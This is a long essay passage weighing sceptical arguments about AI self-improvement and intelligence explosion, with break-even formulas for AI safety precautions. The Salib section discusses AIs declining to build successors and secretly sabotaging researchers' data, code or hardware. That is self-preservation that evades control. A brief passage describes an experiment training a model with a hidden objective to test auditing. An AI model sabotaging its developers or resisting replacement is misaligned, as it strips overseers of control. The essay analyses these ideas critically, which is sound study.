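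The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect explosive growth, in which self-improving systems quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that what we know about growth mostly counts against it.

Thorstad's main evidence is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that one slow part of a process can hold back the whole, that hardware will run into physical limits, and that performance often rises much more slowly than the resources used. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computation for steady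 gains in rating. A Princeton CITP blog post makes the same argument from chess. It includes a calculation in which intelligence would rise only slightly faster than linearly if the speed of improvement grew only with the logarithm of intelligence.

Bloom's figure shows that progress on chips got harder, but it doesn't show that *r* was below 1. An 18-fold increase in effort is about four doublings. Over the same four decades or so, chip density doubled about 20 times, which gives an *r* of roughly 5. At that rate, a system able to turn denser chips directly into chip researchers would have improved at an accelerating rate. Chips can't do that, and AI software may have a much lower *r*, so this doesn't refute Thorstad. But he needs evidence that returns to AI research diminish fast enough to keep *r* below 1, not just that they diminish.

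The conclusion drawn from the chess example depends on the scale used to measure skill. A gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Nobody knows which scale matters for designing AI.

Thorstad has a stronger objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested that a small increase in intelligence could produce a larger increase in the next generation, since Alan Turing designed the computer and the average person designs nothing comparable. One comparison between two people is very little evidence that the pattern would hold through many generations of machines. Settling the question then depends on measurement, to which philosophers can contribute little.

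### An estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether the feedback is already strong enough. They looked for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in staff or compute. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

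The paper sets the return to research, *r*, at 1, based on estimates that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Past models suggest that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which makes the third number 6.5 in the paper's units. The second number, the proportional increase in research effort from each additional ECI point, therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

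Nobody has measured that properly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. That gain works out to 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain.

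The result is sensitive to the figure for algorithmic progress. The same paper lists estimates as high as tenfold a year. With that estimate and the same growth in effort, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent a point, below the 9 percent. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would make *r* lower and the threshold higher. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

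The calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for settling the question. Two of the nine researchers made this point in a note for METR (2026), calling the calibration "very loose" and writing that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". They also expect each ECI point to become more valuable as models improve, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

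A self-improvement loop that passes the threshold can also drop back below it. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. Total compute falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes just under twice as efficient, and further improvements to the faster stage can save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. The need to run experiments could limit progress in a similar way. By one estimate, experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so if a company had a million automated researchers, most of them might be left waiting for chips.

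Other feedback loops can speed up progress. A better model brings in more revenue, which its developer can spend on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues left these loops out of their calculation because they are slower, so a finding that the software loop alone is too weak would not apply to an industry that keeps growing.

### Naam's evidence from inside the laboratories

Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist, makes a more confident case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He refers to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, in which a shortfall that large would mean AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points.

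Naam's most interesting evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help only 86 percent of the time. They succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length was no greater in July than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. Based on benchmark scores, Naam would have expected one of the company's recent models to succeed at that rate on tasks of about four hours. He also points to a graph from Anthropic, in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of research tasks but completes none entirely alone.

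These figures are a good reason to distrust benchmarks, and they make full automation look further away. They are weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research today. A researcher who runs six AI agents may get several times as much done as before, even if each agent needs a correction every 15 minutes and none is autonomous. Naam also acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks differ from those in the benchmarks.

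He also argued that progress showed no sign of acceleration. In early November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the speed-up to AI, though other researchers dispute the finding. Even a steady trend would have been limited evidence for his view. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. An AI developer could pass 1 before anyone saw progress speed up, much as an epidemic can start with a handful of cases. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for example because of spending on chips.

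The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the strongest counterargument. AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems within about three years. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, because a developer can check the results and let models practise thousands of times. He estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person, since it would work ten times as fast and never stop.

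Patel is probably right about the parts of AI research with quick, clear results, such as making a program run faster on the same chips. Other parts give slower or less clear results. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that models will probably need new methods before they can learn as efficiently as people. Cunningham and colleagues also think an acceleration is more likely to begin with work that is easy to check. Progress would then be uneven, much as it would be with a shortage of text, and would disappoint investors who want AI to run a whole company.

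### Whether an AI would build its successor

The law professor Peter Salib suggests in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a capable AI might also decide not to improve itself. He argues that a superintelligent AI would threaten the AI that built it, for the same reasons it is usually thought to threaten people.

The argument is based on the problem of alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its maker intended. Training often produces slightly different goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Salib imagines that developers train a machine to make paper clips, but it comes to value bending metal. If the machine trains a better successor with the same rewards, the successor might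 discover casting and value that instead. The successor would then compete with the first machine for the world's metal.

Copying the original reward wouldn't help, because the goals a system actually learns are spread across billions of parameters that nobody can yet read, so the AI would need to solve alignment first. Salib considers the six orders in which an AI could acquire three abilities: seeing the danger, improving AI and solving alignment. He expects the easiest to come first. Most people can understand the danger, only a few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that acquired the abilities in this order would understand the danger of improving AI before it could do so. If alignment turned out to be easier than he expects, people would probably solve it too. He therefore predicts a plateau at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

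AIs that don't want to build better successors may not be able to prevent them. Today's models help build their successors because their developers tell them to, and a developer can pursue a better model whether or not the current one wants it. Salib concedes that people could create superhuman AI without any self-improving AI. His argument covers only an AI that acts on its own goals, and even that AI might take the risk of building a successor. If its developer plans to replace it within six months anyway, refusing won't save it, and a successor it designed might at least share some of its aims.

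Salib answers that AIs might also stop people from building better models by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. But an AI that secretly sabotages its developer has already escaped control, so a plateau that depended on such sabotage would itself involve a safety failure.

### From ability to power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even very capable AI would change the world quickly. They titled their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* because they think AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so and remained under human control.

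"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them, each of which has its own delays. A model can pass the bar exam, for instance, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet American factories saw most of the productivity gains only in the 1920s. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

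There is some evidence that AI is following this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People already have powerful tools, including AI, and can decide how much authority to give a system. A bank can let an AI recommend payments, require a person to approve the large ones, and cut off the AI's access if it behaves oddly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work.

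The comparison with electricity is limited because adoption can be slow on average but very fast in the places that matter most. AI companies don't have to rebuild a factory to use their own models, as OpenAI's hundredfold increase shows. Many of the delays also come from caution. A hospital tests a new system for years because it is liable for mistakes, but a criminal gang has no such reason to wait. Slow institutions also have a drawback, since a government that takes ten years to adopt AI may take as long to learn how to regulate it.

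Physical work imposes a more stubborn limit. If thinking makes up a fraction *f* of a project and AI makes it *k* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

If a new drug takes two years of analysis and eight years of laboratory work and trials, making the analysis a hundred times faster cuts the total from ten years to about eight. Even instant analysis would save only two years. This example illustrates Pinker's point about observation and experiment.

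Better thinking can still reduce the number of experiments needed. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI helped companies choose drug candidates so well that only seven in ten failed, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs, though each would take just as long. How much physical testing slows progress varies by field. Software development has almost no physical stage, while researchers running a vaccine trial have to wait to see who falls ill. The need for physical testing therefore protects people most from harmful plans that require new factories or new science, and hardly at all from those that need only a computer.

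### Whether intelligence wins

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, questions whether intelligence leads to power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because of the accumulated knowledge and organisation of millions of people. Grace therefore thinks the usual explanation for why humans rule other animals, that each human is clever, is mostly wrong.

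A single AI somewhat smarter than any person would then be less powerful than it sounds. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace notes that an IQ of 130 today goes with only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year in extra income. Power also depends on money, allies and other people's trust, and an AI might have none of these. It can't own property or vote, and its owners would probably keep what it earned.

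She also asks how far AI could exceed human performance. Nobody can beat a good player at noughts and crosses, and most of a fork's value comes from having prongs and a handle, so a better design would add little. In a contest, the other side's AI may also improve and offset the advantage, as when excellent automated prosecutors face equally good automated defence lawyers.

Grace herself gives the main reply, that what matters is how much thinking AI does in total, and that a set of systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could take over. The 20,000 fast copies in the earlier example were equivalent to 420,000 full-time employees, more than four times her figure for the Manhattan Project. She also guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating. We can learn little about such a group from the comparison of incomes, because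 a person with an IQ of 130 still has only one body and needs to sleep.

That leaves trust and legal rights, which depend on what people decide. Grace imagines AIs that have no property or votes but speak so movingly about their own suffering that there is a constant risk people will give them power. Companies might do so for more ordinary reasons, such as to avoid paying someone to check every decision.

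Her comparison with corporations is harder to answer. Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, can do far more than any individual and seek power, yet few people expect them to wipe out humanity. An argument that implies every powerful, goal-directed system is deadly must therefore contain a mistake. The most obvious difference is that a corporation consists of people, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists or resign. The comparison becomes less reassuring as companies replace those people with AI.

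### What these sceptics want done

Hardly any of these writers think limits make precautions unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks whose form nobody can predict, for instance by strengthening defences against cyberattacks. They also want governments to collect better evidence about how people use AI and where it fails. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few organisations, because they think this would concentrate power and leave society more vulnerable if the controls failed.

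Salib wants regulators to concentrate on risks that don't depend on self-improvement, such as hacking, deception and chemical or biological weapons. Naam asks for better data, and Cunningham and colleagues list figures companies could publish, starting with how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI. Grace finds gaps throughout the case for catastrophe but still calls existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern". In *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity worries that fear of self-improvement will lead to bans on useful research, but also supports laws around the world to keep people in practical control of how companies develop AI.

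Thorstad comes closest to drawing the sceptical conclusion. He takes the weakness of the singularity hypothesis as a reason to worry less about existential risk from AI, and therefore to doubt some of the arguments for prioritising the far future. That is a reason to spend less on one kind of scenario, but it doesn't affect whether a bank should test its software against AI hackers.

### Speed and direction

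In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) tries to define how far this sort of doubt can reasonably go. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three predictions: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Williams leans toward what he calls responsible scepticism about all three. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever people can, and doesn't confidently predict that progress in deep learning is about to stall.

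Williams concludes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. Sceptics therefore have to allow that the enthusiasts may be right, and that possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He also concludes that the best sceptical arguments concern only speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than the enthusiasts expect, superintelligence more uneven, and the transformation more gradual, but he thinks they are still right about the direction.

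This fits most of the arguments above. An *r* of 0.7, a shortage of experiments and a slow-moving hospital all delay the same developments. Grace goes a little further and doubts that greater intelligence would bring control even in the long run. Speed also matters more than the word "only" suggests. If a thousandfold improvement in software takes 30 years instead of four, researchers can study each generation of systems before the next arrives, and legislators can correct a bad law. Slower progress gives that work a better chance of succeeding, but doesn't make it unnecessary.

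The economics blogger Noah Smith doubts that the argument about an intelligence explosion is worth having. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), he argues that if an explosion is possible, it will happen. Halving the rate of progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and he doesn't believe anyone could stop progress completely. If an explosion isn't possible, he argues, ordinary progress will still make AI superhuman in most fields within fairly few years. He points out that AI took about three years to go from failing at addition to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and nobody counts that as an explosion.

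His second point is a serious problem for the hope that a weak feedback loop will keep AI safe, because developers could still reach dangerous capability by spending more on chips and research. His first point is less convincing, because delaying an explosion from 2028 to 2030 would roughly double the time left to prepare. Smith answers that safety research could never keep up with an explosion, but work done beforehand would still help determine what kind of system started it.

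## The case for precautions while the limits are unknown

Someone can accept most of the sceptical arguments so far and still want precautions now. The standard reply to those arguments is that AI may turn out to be limited, but nobody knows where the limits are.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio argued that nobody can rule out AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task that needs no physical action. Progress might continue at the same rate, or it might stall and AGI might take decades. He thinks people should plan for both. He also complains that some people talk as though AI will stay at its current level forever, which is itself a forecast that needs evidence.

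### How likely the danger has to be

Rearranging the earlier inequality gives the probability at which a precaution starts to be worth taking. With *f* in place of the earlier *r* for the fraction of the loss *L* that a precaution costing *C* would remove, the probability *p* of dangerous capability has to satisfy

*p* > *C* / (*f* × *L*)

Suppose that *C* is $1 billion and *L* is $10 trillion, which is somewhat less than the International Monetary Fund's estimates of what COVID-19 cost the world economy. A precaution that removes 10 percent of the loss saves $1 trillion if the danger arrives, so it breaks even at a probability of 0.1 percent. A precaution that removes 0.1 percent of the loss saves $10 billion and breaks even at a probability of 10 percent.

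Two people who agree about the future of AI can therefore disagree about what to do. As in the earlier example, someone who largely trusts Landgrebe and Smith might put the chance of losing control to AI at about 2 percent, which is twenty times the first break-even but a fifth of the second. Evidence on whether early safety work does any good would be more useful to this person than more evidence of a plateau.

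Optimists about AI can be in the same position. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy report that the safety researcher Rohin Shah puts the chance that things go well by default at 90 percent. The remaining 10 percent is far above the first break-even probability and equal to the second.

### What counts as strong evidence

Bengio wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about", and thinks the usual arguments often fall far short. The break-even gives this standard a fairly exact meaning, so it doesn't require sceptics to prove a negative.

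Suppose someone gives dangerous capability a 20 percent chance. To lower her estimate below 10 percent, she needs evidence just over 2.25 times as likely if AI stays limited as if it becomes dangerous. Getting below 0.1 percent requires evidence about 250 times as likely. If a disappointing new model is twice as likely in a world where AI stays limited, two independent disappointments would bring her estimate below 10 percent, but it would take eight to bring it below 0.1 percent. Several companies' models can also disappoint for the same reason, such as a chip shortage, so eight poor models may provide much less evidence than eight independent disappointments would.

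Bengio's standard is therefore about right for cheap, effective precautions, but too strict for those that are expensive or achieve little. Sceptics can fairly ask for strong evidence of danger before a government stops a whole industry.

### The comparison with asteroids

People already prepare for some very unlikely disasters. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that many models predict an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation at most once every 500,000 years, though some allow for one every 100,000 years. The chance of such an impact in the next century is just under 0.1 percent at the higher rate and 0.02 percent at the lower. Sotala and Yampolskiy think AGI is considerably more likely than that in the same century, and conclude that the risk is at the very least worth studying.

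The asteroid comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a low probability is reason enough to ignore a danger. But astronomers can estimate the rate of impacts from craters and from asteroids they have counted, while nobody has a record of past AGIs to estimate from. Astronomers also know roughly what to do about an asteroid. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Nobody has shown that any precaution would work against a superintelligence, so the comparison supports research more than any particular remedy.

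### When to start

Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the right time to worry about a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

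Russell also thought the comparison with Mars was misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are putting huge resources into more capable AI. He suggested comparing AI to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat. According to TIME's article *Stuart Russell*, he imagines in his book *Human Compatible* that aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and receive an out-of-office reply.

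The economist Robin Hanson (2020), in *Russell's Human Compatible*, objected that we know far less about future AI than about an asteroid with a known path. He thought it was more like being warned that some "thing" would "interact" with us at some point, when we could expect to know much more a decade beforehand. He compared this to hearing about nuclear weapons in 1500. In such cases, he thought, it is usually best to build up general resources and wait. Engineers have almost always had a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent particular failures. Future AI might also consist of many small services, none of which acts on the whole world.

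Who is right depends on how much warning people will get and how long preparation takes. If clear signs of danger appear ten years before it arrives and preparation takes five years, Hanson is right to wait. If preparation takes twenty years, anyone who waits for the signs will finish ten years late, whether the danger arrives in 2040 or 2080.

Some preparation is slow. Bengio notes that laws, regulators and treaties take many years to set up, if not decades. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan, which failed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970. Research can be slow too. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that nobody knows which sciences safe AI will require, and that even one approach, teaching machines human values, may need economists, mathematicians and philosophers as well as AI researchers. Other work is quick.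 A software company can often fix a known security flaw within weeks, and has no reason to start before someone finds it.

People may also lose very little by waiting. If work started today would remove 10 percent of the loss and the same work started in ten years would remove 9 percent, starting today gains only one percentage point. If people who wait also pay for the work only when the danger appears, the probability of danger at which starting today breaks even rises from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. The argument from lead time is therefore strong for slow work that nobody can catch up on later, such as negotiating a treaty, and weak for most other work.

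### Whether early work can help

Michael Littman objects that early safety work achieves nothing. Kaufman's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) reports that he expected people would probably build machines as clever as themselves eventually. But he thought this was many breakthroughs away, and that nobody could productively reduce the risk from superintelligence in the meantime. Working with deep learning had made him less impressed by it, because results often depended on getting a set of parameters just right. He also worried that researchers on AI risk were drawing conclusions that were consistent with one another but untested against the world, and he said that if nobody can tell whether such work is progress, it probably isn't.

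In an earlier *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman gave a 1 percent chance that a human-level AI with a very fast internet connection would become superhuman within five years. If human-level AI had more than a one in ten chance of arriving, the probability of this scenario alone would exceed the 0.1 percent break-even. His case against early work therefore depends mainly on *f* being close to zero.

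Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that AI safety researchers have published a significant amount of work, but that won't persuade somebody who thinks the work is untested. Their better reply is that AI is already in use, so safety research today is not like designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Researchers can now test their methods on real systems. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment that wasn't possible in 2017, when no comparable model existed. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data.

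Littman's objection still applies to systems that nobody has built, since safety work on language models may not carry over to a new method. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of danger from language models, and present research would prevent 10 percent of the loss. Suppose there is also a 15 percent chance of danger from some later method, and the same research would prevent 0.1 percent of that loss. If *L* is 10,000, the research is worth 50 units against danger from language models and 1.5 against danger from the later method. A sceptic who is certain that language models will stall counts only the 1.5, which is slightly more than a cost of 1.

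People who expect a plateau therefore have another reason to doubt the value of current safety research, but less reason to doubt preparations that don't depend on how the AI works, such as training officials to understand the technology or securing hospital computers. Hanson's general resources could include both of these preparations.

Littman does not seem to have become more worried. He told Amii, a Canadian AI institute, that AI is "not an evil spirit", and he uses jokes and songs to counter fears he considers unfounded.

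### Scarce attention

*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) is mainly about nanotechnology and human enhancement, with machine intelligence as one of several examples. Nordmann objected to arguments that start from a mere possibility and end with an urgent demand, such as the argument that machines may one day act more independently, so we need to change the criminal law to hold them responsible. By the time people reach the demand, they have forgotten the "if" it depends on. He thought such arguments wasted scarce ethical concern that was needed for technologies already in development.

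The break-even rule keeps the "if", because *p* remains in the calculation. But much public talk about superintelligence drops it, and Nordmann's criticism of that talk is fair. His example of a better conditional is that the Netherlands will flood if global warming continues. People who hear this ask whether the trend will continue and whether anyone can stop it, which are both questions about present conditions. Whether AI progress will continue and whether an existing model can help make a weapon are questions of the same kind.

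Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, was less worried about superintelligence than about people handing over authority to machines that understand nothing. Each step is sensible on its own, since a doctor who overrules a more reliable diagnostic program, for example, risks a malpractice suit. But doctors who rely on the program may lose their own skill, and people tend to credit machines with more understanding than they have. Dennett also wanted people to work on preventing a crash of the internet, which he thought could cause enough panic to destroy society within days. His argument supports different precautions from those aimed at superintelligence, and they would be useful even if AI never got much better.

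The rule should count scarcity as part of *C*. If a researcher could prevent 5 units of present harm in the time that an AI safety project would take, *C* for the project is 5 units, and its break-even point rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent.

How much the two kinds of work compete is partly an empirical question. Bengio says that people have asked him to stop discussing catastrophic risks because they think it draws attention away from present harms. He answers that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of campaigns against child labour, and that people concerned about either kind of AI harm want public oversight of AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested for this distraction effect in 2025 with survey experiments on more than 10,000 people. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

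That is good evidence about public concern, but specialists' time is harder to increase. A regulator with twenty engineers can't assign all of them to both problems. The objection is therefore still a reason to prefer work that serves both purposes, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy note that many technical problems matter for both present and future systems. Finding out why a model doesn't follow its instructions is one example.

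### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Critics often compare the case for AI safety to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. A very large finite loss raises nearly the same problem as the infinite loss Yampolskiy used. Suppose *L* is 10^18, counting everyone who might ever live. A precaution that costs 1 and removes 10 percent of the loss then breaks even at a probability of 1 in 10^17, and nobody can tell whether the real probability is above or below that.

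Equally tiny probabilities can support the opposite policy. Halting AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also stop someone from inventing a machine that would have saved the world from an asteroid. Policymakers can't use a method of calculation that supports both halting AI and hurrying it.

Bengio replies that the probabilities are not tiny and that the argument also works with losses that are unacceptable but not infinite. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction-level harm at 5 percent. He accepts that such estimates are largely intuition and can't determine policy alone, and he trusts them about as much as economists' long-term predictions. They are modest support, but the argument doesn't need much. Someone who thinks the researchers' figure is ten times too high still gets 0.5 percent, which is above the first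 break-even.

But the objection also applies to *f*. Even if the danger has a 5 percent chance of occurring, a precaution that costs 1 unit and removes 0.1 percent of the loss is worth only half a unit. Its supporters can make it look worthwhile by choosing a larger *L*, and hardly anyone can prove them wrong, so they need some evidence that the precaution works at all.

A small *f* is not in itself a reason to doubt a project. Ten projects that together cost 10 units and remove 1 percent of the loss have a break-even of 10 percent. If the cost and the benefit are split equally, each project costs 1 unit and removes 0.1 percent of the loss, so its break-even is also 10 percent. People can therefore judge a small project by the evidence for the larger programme it belongs to.

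### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Precautions can also prevent good things. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, complained that gloomy predictions often ignore AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis.

Russell answered that nuclear safety engineers are not against electricity, and that people will lose the benefits of AI if nobody deals with the risks. His example is nuclear power. From 1991 to 2010, the world added capacity at about a tenth of the rate of the years just before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

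This example also supports the other side. Coal and gas supplied much of the electricity that new reactors might have generated, and pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear accidents have. Too much caution can also be deadly. Bengio accepts that slowing down might mean finding a cure for cancer "a bit later", and thinks this may be worthwhile. Some patients would die because of the delay, and an estimate of *C* has to include them. This objection applies to any precaution that slows useful work, but it is much weaker against two weeks of extra testing than against a five-year halt.

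The risk of concentrating power is harder to handle, because a precaution could cause a catastrophe of its own. Let *q* be the amount by which a precaution raises the chance of a lasting abuse of power, and *M* the loss if that happens. The rule becomes

*p* × *f* × *L* > *C* + *q* × *M*

Suppose that a licensing scheme costs 1 unit and would remove 10 percent of a possible loss of 10,000 units. The scheme breaks even if the chance of that loss is 0.1 percent. If it also raises the chance of an equally bad dictatorship by one percentage point, it adds an expected loss of 100 units, and the break-even chance rises to 10.1 percent.

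Bengio shares this concern. He expects rising costs to leave only a few organisations able to train the most advanced models, which would give them immense power even without new restrictions. He would require them to include outside groups in their governance and to let trusted researchers study their models without being able to copy them.

But he also discusses advanced chips that would run only code approved by an authority that the participating countries had chosen together. Whoever controlled that authority could decide who may build advanced AI anywhere in the world. The objection is strongest against measures like this. Precautions also have side effects even if AI turns out to be limited, which is a good reason to prefer rules that are easy to repeal.

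### Cheap and costly precautions

Russell's book quotes Scott Alexander on how little sceptics and believers disagree about AI risk. Alexander wrote that both groups think a couple of bright people should start work on the problem, but that nobody should panic or start trying to ban AI research.

Hanson noticed that Russell was asking for much more than paying a few researchers. Russell wants developers to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives, and to build machines that infer what people want from everything people have done. That would change the standard method of a whole field, so it needs stronger evidence than paying a few researchers does.

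The table compares some precautions using invented costs and effects. The loss is again 10,000 units, and the figures do not account for abuse of power.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of loss removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that helps | 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Research that barely helps | 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Rules on testing and security | 20 | 5% | 4% |
| One-year halt worldwide | 1,000 | 50% | 20% |
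| One-year halt in one country | 500 | 2% | never worth it |

A cost of 1,000 units is $1 trillion, or about 1 percent of the world's yearly output. The halt in one country fails because developers elsewhere would continue. The worldwide halt does better, but it is generous to assume that a year's delay would remove half of the loss.

Whether a worldwide halt is worthwhile also depends heavily on *L*. If the expected loss were a hundred times larger, the halt would break even at a 0.2 percent probability of danger. Two people who agree on that probability can therefore disagree about a halt if one expects a disaster on the scale of a pandemic and the other expects human extinction.

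The size of the loss and the exact probability matter much less when a precaution takes little money or effort. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that was sceptical about AGI risk overall but still considered more research valuable. The legal scholar Richard Posner thought dedicated efforts could wait, but people should gather more information in the meantime.

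Governments could also develop the ability now to halt AI development later. Bengio says a treaty needs a common interest among its signatories and a way to check that they comply. Checking is difficult because software is easy to change and hide. Advanced chips are easier to monitor because only a few companies supply them, but monitoring chips would stop working if somebody found a far cheaper way to train AI.

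Developing ways to monitor chips would cost far less than a halt, and governments could do it without agreeing to one. They would need to guard against abuse of any system they built. A government that expects AI to stay limited could reasonably pay for this work while opposing a halt, and reconsider its opposition if a model crossed a capability threshold.

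## The case for waiting until dangerous capability is measured

Several leading AI developers already have capability thresholds. They treat the present limits of their models as a safeguard, test whether those limits still hold, and plan further precautions for when a model exceeds them. This approach doesn't require predicting whether AI will stall. But it works only if the tests detect a danger early enough and the developers then take the planned precautions.

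### Why people with different forecasts might agree

Waiting has the most to offer when a precaution is expensive. The worldwide halt in the last table cost 1,000 units and removed half of a loss of 10,000, so it was worthwhile only if the probability of danger was above 20 percent. Suppose governments agree to halt only if tests find the danger, and the tests are perfect. Nobody pays if the danger never arrives, so the expected cost falls from *C* to *p* × *C*, and the agreement is worth making when

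*p* × *f* × *L* > *p* × *C*

Because *p*, the probability of danger, cancels out, the decision depends only on whether 5,000 is more than 1,000. A person who puts the danger at 2 percent and a person who puts it at 60 percent should therefore both sign, since they disagree only about how likely the halt is.

Real tests miss some dangers and raise some false alarms. Let *s* be the chance that the tests detect a real danger, and *a* the chance that they raise an alarm when there is none. The condition becomes

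*p* × *s* × *f* × *L* > (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *a*) × *C*

Suppose the tests detect a real danger 80 percent of the time (*s*) and raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time (*a*), and the halt removes 40 percent of the loss instead of 50 because it starts late. The agreement then breaks even if the probability of danger is about 2 percent, a tenth of the break-even probability for halting now. With bad tests, this advantage nearly disappears. If *s* is 30 percent and *a* is 20 percent, the break-even probability is about 18 percent, and the tests also miss 70 percent of real dangers.

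Even with good tests, some people will still have reason not to wait. With the better set of figures, anyone who puts the probability of danger above about 37 percent does better by halting at once, because the harm from missed detections and a late start then outweighs the benefit of making a damaging halt less likely.

Developers have agreed on the general idea more easily than on what their tests show. According to Anthropic's own review of its policy, which Mowshowitz summarises in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the early policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones, and California and New York later put the idea into law. But the policy did not produce a consensus about how much risk particular models posed, especially in biology.

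### How an inability argument works

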